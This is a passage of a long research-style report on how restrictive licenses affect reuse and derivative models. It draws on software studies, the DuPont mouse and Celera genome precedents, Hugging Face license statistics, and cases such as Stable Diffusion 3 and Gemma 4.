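Projects whose owners had given up all rights by dedicating the code to the public domain had lower odds of being copied in JavaScript and Ruby. This is the opposite of what one would expect if fewer conditions meant more reuse. Jahanshahi and colleagues suspect that legal doubt discouraged copying, since some countries don't let authors waive copyright completely. Another possible explanation is that owners who choose such dedications publish different kinds of code.

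License type matters little in this model compared with the size and activity of the project. Deviance measures how badly a statistical model fits, so a predictor is more useful the more deviance it removes. The number of files reduced deviance by 65,912, the time since the last commit by 30,987 and the number of commits by 23,749. License type reduced it by 874, and letting its effect vary by language reduced it by another 1,799. Together, the two license effects account for less than 2% of the total reduction, compared with 43% for the number of files.

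Part of this imbalance arises because the study records only whether a project was copied from at all, which inevitably gives project size a large role. If every file had a one-in-a-thousand chance of attracting a copier, a project with 5 files would have a 0.5% chance of at least one copy, and a project with 1,820 files, the median in the sample, would have an 84% chance. This measure would also miss the effect of a license that cut the number of copiers from a thousand to a hundred. And the model adjusts for forks, which are copies of a whole project made on sites such as GitHub, although a license could plausibly affect those too. The deviance figures therefore show that license type is a poor guide to whether anyone has copied from a project, but they don't measure how much copying a license prevents.

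Much copying happens without clear permission. The researchers found 212 million pairs of projects in which one had copied at least ten file versions from the other. Even when they gave projects with several licenses the benefit of the doubt, they rated 39% of these pairs as high-risk for noncompliance. The largest high-risk group, 35 million pairs, consisted of projects with no license copying from other projects with no license, so the copiers had no stated permission. The researchers based the ratings on a table of license combinations, not a legal review, so the ratings don't prove infringement. The count also excludes people who read a license and decided not to copy.

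Most of this reuse was missing from the projects' declared dependencies. In a sample of 57,341 high-risk project pairs, only 2.4% had a declared dependency between them. Records of declared parent models on the Hugging Face Hub are incomplete in the same way.

### Earlier software studies

Economists and management researchers had studied similar questions since the 2000s, with much smaller samples, and disagreed about whether restrictive licenses attract or repel contributors. Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Scope of Open Source Licensing*, examined nearly 40,000 projects on the hosting site SourceForge and found that those with less restrictive licenses had more contributors. According to a summary by Jahanshahi and colleagues, Fershtman and Gandal (2007) found that projects with restrictive licenses had more contributors, while those with permissive licenses had more output per contributor.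 Colazo and Fang (2009) linked copyleft, a restrictive type of license, to longer involvement by developers.

The 2026 results don't settle this dispute. Projects in C and C++ did slightly worse at gaining authors after turning permissive, which fits Fershtman and Gandal, but projects in Go did slightly better, with a ratio of 1.08. The results on lasting activity also differ by language, and Colazo and Fang's finding holds in C and C++ but not in Python. Perhaps each of the older studies was right about the mix of programmers it sampled.

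Stewart, Ammeter and Maruping (2006) found that users were most interested in projects with a less restrictive license and a sponsor that wasn't a company. The effect of the license on development activity also depended on the sponsor. A study that averages over all sponsors could therefore find almost no effect even if the license mattered a good deal to some projects.

The disagreement is also partly indirect, because contributors and downstream users want different things. The GPL's guarantee of openness attracts volunteers but can deter companies that want a closed product. Copyleft could therefore increase the number of people who improve the original project while reducing the number who build something separate from it. For open-weight models, the relevant measure is how many people build something separate, and contributor counts are a poor proxy for that.

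### Easier terms for engineered mice

None of the software studies could assign licenses at random or find an outside event that had a similar effect. Such an event occurred in biology in the late 1990s and involved mice.

Scientists genetically alter mice to study human disease, and other laboratories reuse the strains in new experiments. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of making such mice, called Cre-lox and Onco. Its license required researchers to report their progress every year, limited the informal exchange of mice and gave DuPont a share of revenue from any resulting commercial product. After pressure from scientists, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated much easier terms for academics, in July 1998 for Cre-lox and in July 1999 for Onco. Researchers then only had to complete a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American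 Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used the agreements to estimate the effect of DuPont's terms on follow-on research. Scientists who use a mouse strain normally cite the article that first described it, so citations to that article can serve as a measure of follow-on research. The study compared 130 articles on Cre-lox and Onco mice with 2,041 articles on mice that the agreements didn't affect. Most of the mice in the comparison group were made by a third method, called knock-out. The University of Utah had a patent on that method too, but never enforced the patent against researchers.

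The study compared changes in citations to the DuPont mice with changes in citations to unaffected mice. If citations to the unaffected mice fell by 10% as the articles aged, while citations to the DuPont mice rose by 17%, the estimated effect of the agreements would be a 30% increase (1.17 / 0.90 = 1.30). A lasting difference in quality between two strains can't distort this comparison, because each article serves as its own baseline. The calculation assumes that citations to the two groups would have followed the same trend without the agreements. Murray and colleagues found no significant difference in trend beforehand, but their year-by-year estimates were imprecise because there were so few DuPont mice.

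Citations to the DuPont mice rose by 30% relative to the others, which means the old terms had held research about 23% below the level it later reached. The increase was 22% in the first three years after a two-year adjustment period and 43% after that.

Most of the growth in citations came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited the strain before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among those who had was not statistically significant. The citing articles also used more keywords that were new to the strain, which suggests that researchers were using the mice in different areas of research. A laboratory that already has a license and a productive line of work can continue under strict terms, but one with a speculative idea has to cover the costs of a license before it knows whether the idea will lead to anything.

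The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (2016) reports that DuPont's easier terms did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, although its strict terms might have been expected to strengthen the incentive to invent.

The two DuPont methods are useful for thinking about models because they differed in how easily scientists could get the mice. The Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit that breeds and supplies research mice, had openly defied DuPont by distributing Onco mice since the early 1990s, so the 1999 agreement mainly removed the legal risk. Before 1998, Cre-lox mice were hard to obtain except through colleagues, who often wanted co-authorship in return. Citations rose by 27% for Onco and 47% for Cre-lox. The larger rise for Cre-lox is what one would expect if both legal terms and physical access matter, though the comparison rests on only 28 Cre-lox articles.

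### Celera's gene data

DuPont relied on patents, which bind everyone, while the company Celera relied on a contract with terms similar to those of a gated, non-commercial AI model.

In 2001 Celera published a draft of the human genome in competition with the public Human Genome Project. Anyone could view the data on Celera's website or order a free DVD, after agreeing not to redistribute the data or use it commercially. Companies that wanted more paid between $5 million and $15 million a year, and anyone with a commercial discovery had to negotiate a license. The restrictions lasted only until the public project sequenced the same genes and released them without conditions, which it had done for all of them by 2003.

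Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 genes that Celera sequenced first with 2,851 that the public project released in 2001. By 2009, the Celera genes averaged 1.2 publications each and the public genes averaged 2.1. Diagnostic tests used 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the public genes.

These raw gaps are misleading because the public project had targeted medically important genes first, leaving Celera with less promising ones. Williams measured each gene's promise by the number of earlier publications on it. Adjusting for this shrank the gap from 0.88 to 0.33 publications per gene, so differences between the genes accounted for well over half of the apparent effect. Comparisons of derivative counts on the Hub have no equally good measure of how promising a model looked before its release.

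Williams also ran two tests that avoid comparing Celera's genes with non-Celera genes. The first followed each gene over time, and research on it increased in the first year after Celera's restrictions ended. The second compared Celera genes with each other. The public project freed 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the earlier publication record didn't predict which genes were freed later. Annual publications on the two groups soon converged, but knowledge of what the genes do remained about a year behind for the 2003 group through the end of the data.

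Across these tests, Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by roughly 20 to 30%, a range repeated in the journal version, Williams (2013). The mouse figure of 23% falls within that range, which is surprisingly close agreement for two studies of different materials, one involving patents and the other a contract.

Some of the lost research would have been legal. Celera allowed academics to use the data for non-commercial work, but one scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing it with her graduate students. Vague terms can deter people the licensor didn't mean to exclude.

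Both results measure how much work people did with the restricted material, so neither shows that total research fell by 20 or 30%. Williams says that scientists who avoided a Celera gene may have worked on another gene instead. Murray and colleagues believe that scientists who were put off by DuPont's terms for using the mice took up different projects.

### Terraform and OpenTofu

Work on software can move elsewhere almost intact after a license change, as a 2023 dispute shows. For years, the company HashiCorp published Terraform, its widely used program for setting up cloud servers, under the Mozilla Public License, a weak copyleft license. In August 2023 it announced that new versions would use the Business Source License, which forbids using the software in products that compete with HashiCorp's own.

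Several firms that sold such products, along with other users, took the last version released under the Mozilla license, which HashiCorp could not withdraw, and began to develop it separately. The Linux Foundation adopted the project in September 2023 under the name OpenTofu, and the first stable release followed in January 2024.

After Terraform's license changed, the same kind of work continued under another name, so counting only the projects built on new versions of Terraform could make the license appear to have slowed that work. The change left two teams maintaining similar programs and users choosing between them. It would not have qualified for the regression on license switches, because Jahanshahi and colleagues class the Mozilla license, which Terraform used before the change, as restrictive.

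Elasticsearch, a search program, is a similar case to Terraform. In 2021 its makers adopted terms that stopped cloud companies from selling it as a managed service. Amazon responded with its own branch, OpenSearch. In 2024 the makers of Elasticsearch added the AGPL as a license option.

Both forks had wealthy backers and a recent, freely licensed version to start from. Without those, a restriction is more likely to stop work than to move it to a fork. No one could fork Celera's genome sequence, so scientists had to accept its terms or wait for the public project.

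### What carries over to model weights

The mouse and gene studies are a better guide to open-weight models than the software regressions, because they are better designed and because DuPont and Celera imposed terms closer to those in AI licenses. Their estimate of 20 to 30% is a reasonable starting point for the effect of a non-commercial license on derivatives of the model that carries it. Several differences between biology and the Hub should change that number, some raising it and others lowering it.

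Biologists are easy to find because they publish under their own names, and they work for universities that have lawyers and reputations to protect. Many universities told their scientists not to share DuPont's mice informally. A company that builds on a model is in much the same position, but a pseudonymous hobbyist isn't, so the effect on hobbyists is probably smaller than 20%.

The effect of a license also depends on how much work the derivative takes. Making a new strain of mouse took at least 18 months, and few people would spend that long on something a patent holder might later claim. Quantizing a model can take minutes, so an uploader who deletes the file after the developer complains loses very little. License terms should therefore most deter derivatives that take a lot of time or money, such as a large fine-tune intended for a commercial product.

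The availability of substitutes, however, points to a larger effect for AI models than for genes. A scientist who studies a particular disease can't easily swap one gene for another, whereas a developer can often switch to a similar model under Apache 2.0. A restrictive license could therefore reduce its own model's derivatives by more than 30%, mostly because developers would switch to other models, as with OpenTofu but without needing to create a fork. Forking is harder with weights than with code. Developers can keep fine-tuning an older, freely licensed model, but keeping up with its successor may require a new training run that volunteers can't afford.

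Access is another difference. Weights on an ungated page are like Onco mice after the Jackson Laboratory began to supply them, because anyone can get a copy and only the legal risk remains. Weights behind a gate with manual approval are more like Cre-lox mice. If the mouse results apply to models, a license combined with such a gate should reduce derivatives more than a license alone.

Temporary restrictions may also cause a more lasting loss of follow-on work for models than for genes. Research on Celera's genes recovered once the terms lapsed, because the genes were as interesting to researchers in 2004 as they had been in 2002. A language model can be out of date within a year, so if a developer relaxes its terms after twelve months, many of the people who would have built on the model will have moved on to a newer one.

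These studies can't be used to estimate how license terms affect the people who most worry AI safety researchers. DuPont and Celera wanted money, and the scientists they deterred were mostly trying to do useful research. Even a scientist who used an Onco mouse without a license had good reason to publish the result and cite the source, but someone who removes a model's refusals may have no such reason.

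## Whether restrictively licensed models have fewer derivatives

Researchers can look for a similar effect on the Hub by comparing models with different licenses. Most such studies measure activity or downloads rather than derivatives, and none controls for how appealing the models are.

### Activity by license in 2023

Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, collected records of 348,181 models in October 2023, when the Hub was about an eighth of its present size. They sorted the models into those with a permissive license, a restrictive license or no license, leaving out licenses used by fewer than 100 repositories, and compared the groups on eight measures. Six measure activity in the model's own repository: likes, discussions, people who start discussions, commits, people who make commits, and community size (everyone who has started a discussion or made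 a commit). The other two are downloads over the previous 30 days and the number of Spaces (web applications hosted on the Hub) that use the model.

Osborne and colleagues report that permissively licensed models had the most activity on every measure, followed by restrictively licensed models and then unlicensed ones. All the differences were statistically significant, but in a comparison of 339,502 models even a trivial difference would be significant.

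Their results allow a rough estimate of the gaps. Their test, Mann-Whitney U, compares every permissive model with every restrictive one and counts how often the permissive model scores higher, with ties counting as half. They report these counts but not the group sizes. Their other figures imply roughly 72,000 permissive and 42,000 restrictive models, or about 3 billion pairs. On that basis, the permissive model scored higher in about 66% of pairs for commits, 62% for downloads, 50% for use in Spaces and 48% for likes, where 50% means no difference. So the permissive lead may have been moderate on some measures and absent on others, although the researchers state that it held on all of them.

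None of the eight measures counts derivatives, which are in other people's repositories. A commit is a change to the model's own files, and 87% of models had a single contributor. The closest measure to reuse is use in Spaces, which had a correlation of 0.66 with likes but only 0.29 with downloads, so a license associated with more downloads wasn't necessarily associated with more reuse. The researchers also describe a moderate to strong correlation between licensing and activity, but the coefficients they show relate one kind of activity to another within each license group, not licensing to activity.

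The most obvious alternative explanation for the low activity of unlicensed models is that their uploaders are less careful. Someone who chooses a license probably also writes instructions and uploads working files. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared popular and unpopular models in a sample of 66,909 and found that the popular ones had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to GitHub and to papers. Suppose licenses have no effect on downloads, and careful uploaders' models get 10 downloads each while careless uploaders' models get 2. If the two groups are equal in number, and 80% of careful uploaders but only 20% of careless ones choose a license, licensed models will still average 8.4 downloads and unlicensed ones 3.6.

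Sponsorship and quality can distort the comparison between permissive and restrictive models in the same way. Many of the models that Spaces used most came from a handful of companies with reputations and marketing budgets. The most-used model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, appeared in 1,747 Spaces and carried an OpenRAIL license. OpenRAIL licenses accounted for about a quarter of the license labels in the data, so a restrictive group that included them would consist largely of image generators and their offshoots. Comparing that group with the permissive one would partly mean comparing image models with text models.

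The study is now mostly of historical interest. Its data predate Llama 3, FLUX and nearly all of the derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

### FLUX.1 [dev] at the top of the ranking

In a later snapshot of 1.86 million models, Laufer and colleagues found that FLUX.1 [dev] had the most children (models derived directly from it), despite its non-commercial license. This is evidence against the idea that restrictive terms keep model families small.

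FLUX had more children than any other model on the Hub despite its non-commercial license, so such a license does not prevent a model from attracting a large family. It is also hard to believe that such terms deter almost everyone. If the license had put off 99% of potential developers, FLUX would have had a hundred times as many children without it.

FLUX could still have ranked first if its license had reduced its derivatives by a smaller amount. If it had 30,000 derivatives, to use an invented figure, and its license had reduced the number by a quarter, it would have had 40,000 under Apache 2.0. The top-ranked model is also a poor guide to the average, because something exceptional about it put it first. FLUX was among the strongest open image generators when it came out, and people who wanted its image quality had few substitutes.

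Non-commercial terms are also unusually unlikely to deter people who build on image generators. Many of them are hobbyists who train small adapters for an artistic style and share them for free, which the FLUX license allows. The license should mainly deter companies, but a company that fine-tunes an image generator for its own product often has no reason to publish the result, so its model would be missing from the Hub whether or not the license deterred it. Counts of public derivatives therefore probably understate the effect of non-commercial terms, by an unknown amount. A fairer test would compare FLUX.1 [dev] with its maker's own Apache-licensed model.

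### License shares by repository and by download

A different kind of evidence comes from counting how common each license is. The answer depends heavily on what one counts.

| | What it counts | Permissive or open licenses | No license recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk, May 2026 | About 2.9 million models, equally weighted | About a fifth | Almost 70% |
| Chae and colleagues, January 2026 | The 500 most-downloaded models, equally weighted | 61.4% | 15.0% |
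| Longpre and colleagues, 2025 | Downloads of 2,875 popular models | 55.1% | 31.2% |

There is little sign that popular models are more permissively licensed than models on the Hub as a whole, once unlabeled models are excluded. Permissive licenses appear three times as common among popular models, but nearly all of that gap comes from missing labels. RedMonk found that more than two thirds of the models with a license carry one approved by the Open Source Initiative. Apache was about 2.5 times as common as MIT, and the OpenRAIL family came next. In the sample that Chae and colleagues examined, 307 of the 425 models with an explicit license, or 72%, had a permissive one. The two categories don't match exactly, since the Open Source Initiative also approves copyleft licenses.

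The share of models without a license is uncertain. In *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders*, Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues (2026) found licenses on 637,980 of 2.95 million models in July 2026, which would leave 78% without one. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* put the unlicensed share at about half.

Researchers also disagree about which licenses are permissive. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) concludes that the most downloaded and most liked text generators mostly have permissive licenses, but it counts any license that allows both commercial and research use as permissive, including Gemma's and Llama's. Chae and colleagues do not count those two as permissive. Including Gemma would raise their 61.4% figure to 64.8%, and including Llama would raise it further.

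Download shares weight each model by its use, so a few models dominate them. In the 2023 data, 1% of models accounted for 99% of downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal logs, which let them count at most one download per user per model per day. Annotators recorded the licenses of popular models. The table below, from the paper's 2026 revision, gives each license type's share of those models' downloads.

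| License type | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open use | 81.4% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 55.1% |
| Acceptable use policy | 0.0% | 14.5% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Attribution required | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| None documented | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Longpre and colleagues describe this as a move from open-use licenses mainly toward licenses with acceptable use policies. Their figures only partly support that description. Between the first period and the last, the share of undocumented licenses rose by about 14 percentage points, while the share of use-policy licenses rose by about 10. The use-policy share also peaked in 2023 and has been lower since.

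The 2023 jump probably happened because people wanted to generate images, and had little to do with which licenses they preferred. Image generators rose from 0.3% to 27.9% of downloads over the same interval, following the release of Stable Diffusion, which had an OpenRAIL license.

Repository counts are also hard to interpret because every derivative is itself a repository with its own license label. If most of Qwen's derivatives keep the Apache label, they add tens of thousands of Apache-licensed models to the total, even if no other developer has chosen Apache for a new model. A high Apache share could then result from Qwen's popularity. Testing whether permissive licenses attract derivatives would require the number of derivatives per parent, which a license share doesn't show.

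### Licenses and derivatives of the main families

Counts by model family come closer to answering the question. According to Hugging Face's 2026 report on open models, as quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives by about the middle of the year. That was 4.7 times as many as Llama, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. Google's models had 82,506, though that presumably includes derivatives of older models such as BERT as well as Gemma. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gave earlier counts of 113,000 for Qwen, 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek.

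| Family | Usual license terms | Derivatives on the Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0 | 151,448 |
| Gemma (Google) | Google's own terms until Gemma 4, permissive since | Up to 82,506 |
| Llama (Meta) | Meta's own licenses, with a use policy | About 32,000 |
| DeepSeek | MIT for R1 and later models, the company's own agreement for some earlier ones | About 6,000 (earlier count) |
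| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | No comparable count |
| Mistral | Apache 2.0 for the best-known early models, mixed since | No comparable count |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | A modified MIT license for some models | No comparable count |

Some Kimi and Mistral models use a modified MIT license. RedMonk points out that the changes mean it is no longer MIT or open source, but a reader who sees "MIT" in the name may assume there are no extra conditions. Uploaders usually label these models "other", so a search for MIT models will mostly miss them.

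The model family with the most derivatives is permissively licensed, but the rest of the table doesn't follow that pattern. DeepSeek has far fewer derivatives than Llama, even though its recent models have more permissive licenses. DeepSeek's main models are also very large. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which makes fine-tuning impractical for nearly everyone who might want to do it.

### Qwen and Llama

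Qwen's rise at Llama's expense looks like the strongest evidence that permissive licensing leads to more derivatives. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and calculated each developer's share of new derivatives each month. They counted only derivatives that named one of these models as their parent and had more than five downloads, and they excluded copies converted to run on personal computers. These filters remove much of the distortion from users who upload many such copies. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11%.

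The months before that peak tell against a simple story about licenses. In January 2024 European models accounted for 58% of new derivatives, and Lambert and Brand credit Europe's early lead entirely to two models from the French company Mistral, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Both were under Apache 2.0. Llama, with its naming rules and use policy, then overtook them. So a restrictive family displaced a permissive one, and within about a year a different permissive family displaced that. (Lambert and Brand partly explain the success of Llama 3 by its "permissive license", which shows again how loosely people use the word.)

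Qwen had other advantages over Llama. Alibaba released models often and in many sizes, including small ones that a hobbyist can train. The Qwen3 family has 66 models, and in February 2026 six of the small ones had about as many downloads as all the models from six competing organizations combined. Meta released few models over the same period. The best Chinese open model also passed the best American one in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to pick the best model available.

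A permissive license isn't enough by itself to make a model widely used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looks beyond the Hub at which models scientists use in their papers. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 22.0% used Qwen, 1.9% used Gemma and 0.7% used gpt-oss. OpenAI's gpt-oss has the same license as most Qwen models, though it came out only in August 2025 and had less time to gain users. Commercial restrictions also matter least in academic research, so Qwen's large lead there suggests that much of its appeal comes from something other than its license.

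Lambert and Brand also compare each model's downloads, rather than its derivatives, with those of similarly sized models at the same age. The larger version of gpt-oss had roughly 17 to 20 times the typical number for its size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had far fewer than is typical for theirs. All three have permissive licenses, so license terms don't explain the difference.

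Licensing could still have contributed to the fall in Llama's share. Llama's terms were restrictive both when its share was at its highest and when it was falling, so a change in those terms can't explain the fall. But the same terms can drive away more users once a good substitute exists. A company that had accepted Meta's conditions in early 2024 could switch to Qwen a year later and give up very little. On this account, Qwen's performance made switching practical, and Llama's license gave users another reason to switch.

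If that account is right, companies should have left Llama faster than hobbyists did, because they have products to protect and lawyers to advise them. If both groups left at the same rate, performance and model size would be the more likely explanation. Published shares don't separate the two groups, so Qwen's rise doesn't show which explanation is right.

These are shares of a growing total, so a model can lose share while developers keep building on it. Llama gained about 5,000 derivatives between Hugging Face's two counts, even though its share of new ones stayed far below its peak.

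### The regression nobody has run

No published study appears to have estimated how license type relates to derivative counts while controlling for other differences between models. Wu and colleagues used the closest method. They recorded 31 features of each model, including its size and documentation, and trained classifiers to predict popularity, measured by downloads and likes rather than derivatives. They recorded whether each model had a license, but not which one.

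A useful study would start with base models and count the derivatives each one gained in its first twelve months, so that older models had no advantage. It could then fit a model such as

log(expected derivatives) = a + b × restrictive + c × gated + d × log(parameters) + e × benchmark score + effects for model type, release month and developer.

Here "restrictive" equals 1 for a restrictively licensed model and 0 for a permissive one, and "gated" equals 1 for a gated model and 0 for an ungated one. The coefficient of interest is b. If b were −0.29, a restrictively licensed model would be expected to have e^−0.29, or about 75%, as many derivatives as an otherwise similar permissive one. That reduction of about a quarter would be in the middle of the range from the mouse and gene studies. A negative binomial regression would suit the data, because most models have few derivatives and a few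 have thousands.

The regression should use benchmark scores from each model's release and leave out later downloads and likes, since the license may have affected those. Researchers should estimate separate effects for non-commercial terms, use restrictions and copyleft, which have different aims and probably deter different people. They should also analyze fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies separately, and count distinct uploaders as well as models, because one account that quantizes many models could otherwise determine the result.

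Undeclared parents are harder to deal with. If a developer conceals which model theirs was built from, the regression would count the derivative as one that the license had deterred. Comparing model weights could identify some of the undeclared parents, at least for a sample of models.

Even a good estimate of b would describe only the model that carries the license, because developers deterred by the license may build on another model instead. To measure the effect on the total number of derivatives, researchers would need to compare whole categories of model, such as small language models or image generators, before and after a strong model with a permissive license became available.

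The developer effects are the most demanding part, because with them included, a developer contributes to the estimate of b only if it has released models under both kinds of terms. They are needed because the estimate for Llama's license would otherwise include the effects of everything else distinctive about Meta, such as its computing budget and fame.

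## License changes and sibling models under different licenses

Several developers have released models under both more and less restrictive terms. Google and DeepSeek replaced their own agreements with standard permissive licenses. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, loosened a license in 2024 and tightened a use policy in 2025. Black Forest Labs has twice published a model with a non-commercial license alongside an Apache-licensed one. Comparing models from the same developer removes much of the bias from the developer's fame and budget, but developers rarely change a license without changing the model too.

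### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences, the method used in the mouse study, is the standard way to estimate the effect of a change in license terms. Here it would mean comparing the growth of a relicensed model family with the growth of a similar family whose terms stayed the same.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a relicensed family gained 400 derivatives a month before the change and 700 afterward, while a comparison family went from 500 to 650. The first grew by a factor of 1.75 and the second by 1.30, so the estimated effect of the license change is 1.75/1.30, or about 35% more derivatives. Looking only at the relicensed family would give an estimate of 75%, which includes growth that both families shared.

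The 35% estimate is right only if both families would have grown by the same percentage without the license change. If they would have gained the same number of derivatives, the relicensed family would have reached 550, and the effect would be an increase of about 27% (700 instead of 550). Several months of data from before the change would help a researcher decide which assumption fits better.

Developers who switch families also distort the estimate. Suppose the new license drew 50 derivatives a month away from the comparison family, which would otherwise have reached 700. Without switching, the comparison family would have grown by a factor of 1.40, and at that rate the relicensed family would have reached 560 under its old terms. The relicensed family's true gain was therefore 25% rather than the estimated 35%. Of its 140 additional derivatives, 50 would have existed anyway as derivatives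 of the other family.

### Stable Diffusion 3

Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on June 12, 2024. Companies had built businesses on the earlier versions, whose terms were permissive enough to allow it, and feared the new license would bring fees they couldn't afford, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*.

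On June 17 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, temporarily banned all SD3 models and any model trained on images SD3 had generated. Justin Maier, Civitai's chief executive, wrote that the license seemed to give Stability AI too much power over both kinds of model. Stability AI had lost its chief executive and many of its researchers, and Maier worried that whoever later owned the rights might demand fees or force people to take their models down.

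Other companies shared some of these concerns. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-generation site Invoke, read the license as denying fine-tuners ownership of their own models. Maier, Keirsey and the creator of ComfyUI, a popular interface for image models, then announced the Open Model Initiative to develop openly licensed alternatives. On June 27, Civitai published emails from its talks with Stability AI. According to Landian News' *Stability AI Announces New License Agreement*, the emails indicated that even people who downloaded derivatives would need permission.

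Stability AI revised the license on July 5, according to *Stable Diffusion 3 is Free for Everyone* (Ekaterina, 2024). Individuals and businesses with annual revenue of up to $1 million could now use the model commercially for free, with no cap on the number of images. In its *License Update*, Stability AI also promised never to ask these users to delete their fine-tunes if they complied with the law, the license and the company's acceptable use policy.

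The same post says that hobbyists who distribute fine-tunes without charge could "continue" doing so for free. Civitai's ban had therefore stopped people from sharing work on its site that Stability AI evidently meant to allow. Even pseudonymous hobbyists who never read licenses, and whom no developer would bother to sue, couldn't upload SD3 fine-tunes there. License terms can affect such people through a platform that has more to lose than they do.

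Civitai had lifted the ban by July 2025 and was again hosting derivatives of Stability AI's newer models, though not many. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) counts a total of 563 derivatives of SD3, its successor Stable Diffusion 3.5 and several other models in the site's online image generator, and adds that they had "historically seen very limited use". The older Stable Diffusion XL already had thousands of declared children on the Hugging Face Hub by July 2024. The two sites count differently, and Civitai may have hosted other derivatives outside its generator, but SD3 clearly didn't become a popular base model.

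### Whether SD3 failed because of its license

SD3 Medium was also bad at drawing people. Within days of the release, users were filling a Reddit forum with pictures of mangled hands and upside-down bodies. Stability AI conceded that the model had "critical quality issues", mainly with body poses and with words that were rare in its training data. Many users blamed the company for filtering sexual images out of that data. Stability AI's research paper confirms that the company filtered out such images, but not that the filtering caused the problem.

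The July revision offers a rough test of whether the license or the model's quality was the main obstacle to derivatives, because it changed the terms but not the weights. Derivatives apparently stayed rare after Stability AI fixed the license, which suggests that quality was the main obstacle.

The test is flawed because Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 less than four weeks after the revision, and some people who might have returned to SD3 probably went to FLUX instead. But FLUX.1 [dev] had the stricter license. It allowed fine-tunes only for non-commercial purposes, while the July terms let a small business sell a fine-tune of SD3. So many people built on FLUX anyway, which suggests they cared more about image quality than about the license.

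Stable Diffusion XL complicates this explanation. In December 2023, Maier complained that its makers had spoiled its anatomy, too, by filtering out sexual images. Many people built on it anyway, and fine-tuners can often fix a base model's weaknesses. SD3 needed more fixing than its predecessor, and the ban removed it from the site where hobbyists would most naturally have shared their fixes. So the license may have prolonged the quality problem.

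Quality still looks like the larger cause, because the original license was in force for only about three weeks and SD3 didn't recover in the following year. Monthly counts of SD3 derivatives before and after July 5 would be better evidence, especially alongside counts for Stable Diffusion XL, but nobody seems to have published them. Even those counts couldn't separate the effect of the license from that of the ban.

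### Stability AI's 2025 ban on sexual content

A year later Stability AI tightened its terms. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), effective July 31, applies to anyone who uses or distributes the company's technology, including people who run the weights on their own computers. The new restrictions include a ban on generating sexually explicit content.

This change shows a weakness in Stability AI's promise of July 2024. The company had said it wouldn't ask people to delete their fine-tunes or images if they followed its use policy, but it writes that policy and can change it. Maier had worried that a future owner might demand money, whereas the new restriction came from the existing company and concerned content.

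Civitai announced its response two days before the policy took effect. It withdrew the affected Stability AI models and the 563 derivatives from its online generator. It also removed every image rated R or above made with them and banned new ones. Uploaders had seven days to download their images.

The notice describes fewer than 6,000 images and no deleted models. The policy removed a convenient way to run the 563 derivatives, but all of them stayed available for download on the site, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could keep using them.

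People who wanted to make sexual images could also keep using Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and derivatives of XL, which the policy didn't affect and which remained available on Civitai for sexual content. These older models have OpenRAIL licenses, which presumably don't bind their users to Stability AI's later policies. Stricter terms that apply only to a developer's newer models will have little effect while people still prefer the older ones.

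Comparing the amount of sexual content on Civitai before and after July 2025 wouldn't isolate the effect of the policy either, because the site was adding its own restrictions that year. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site banned models designed to imitate real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation. Payment processors could cut off Civitai's income, which was a more immediate threat than a license dispute over models that few people used.

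### Gemma's move to Apache 2.0

Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on April 2, 2026. In its launch post, Google presented the new license as a response to developer feedback. A companion post gave three reasons: autonomy to modify the models, control over where they run, and clarity about rights and duties. Only the third clearly depends on the new license, since the old terms already let people modify Gemma and run it on their own machines.

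Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the *ATOM Report*, predicted in his newsletter Interconnects that Apache 2.0 will "massively boost adoption" (*Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed*, 2026). He argues that mid-sized and large companies adopt a model more slowly when their lawyers have to approve its terms. But he expects Gemma 4's success to depend entirely on how easy it is to use. Earlier Gemma models had trouble with common software tools and performed worse after fine-tuning, so their license terms weren't the only obstacle to their adoption.

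A fair test would compare Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 at the same age, and the published figures don't allow it. For Gemma 4 there are a few scattered counts:

| Date in 2026 | What the figure covers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A few weeks after release | Community models built on Gemma 4 | Nearly 1,500 |
| Early July | Fine-tunes of the instruction-tuned E2B model | 253 |
| Mid-July | Fine-tunes, adapters and quantizations of the pretrained E4B model | 119 |

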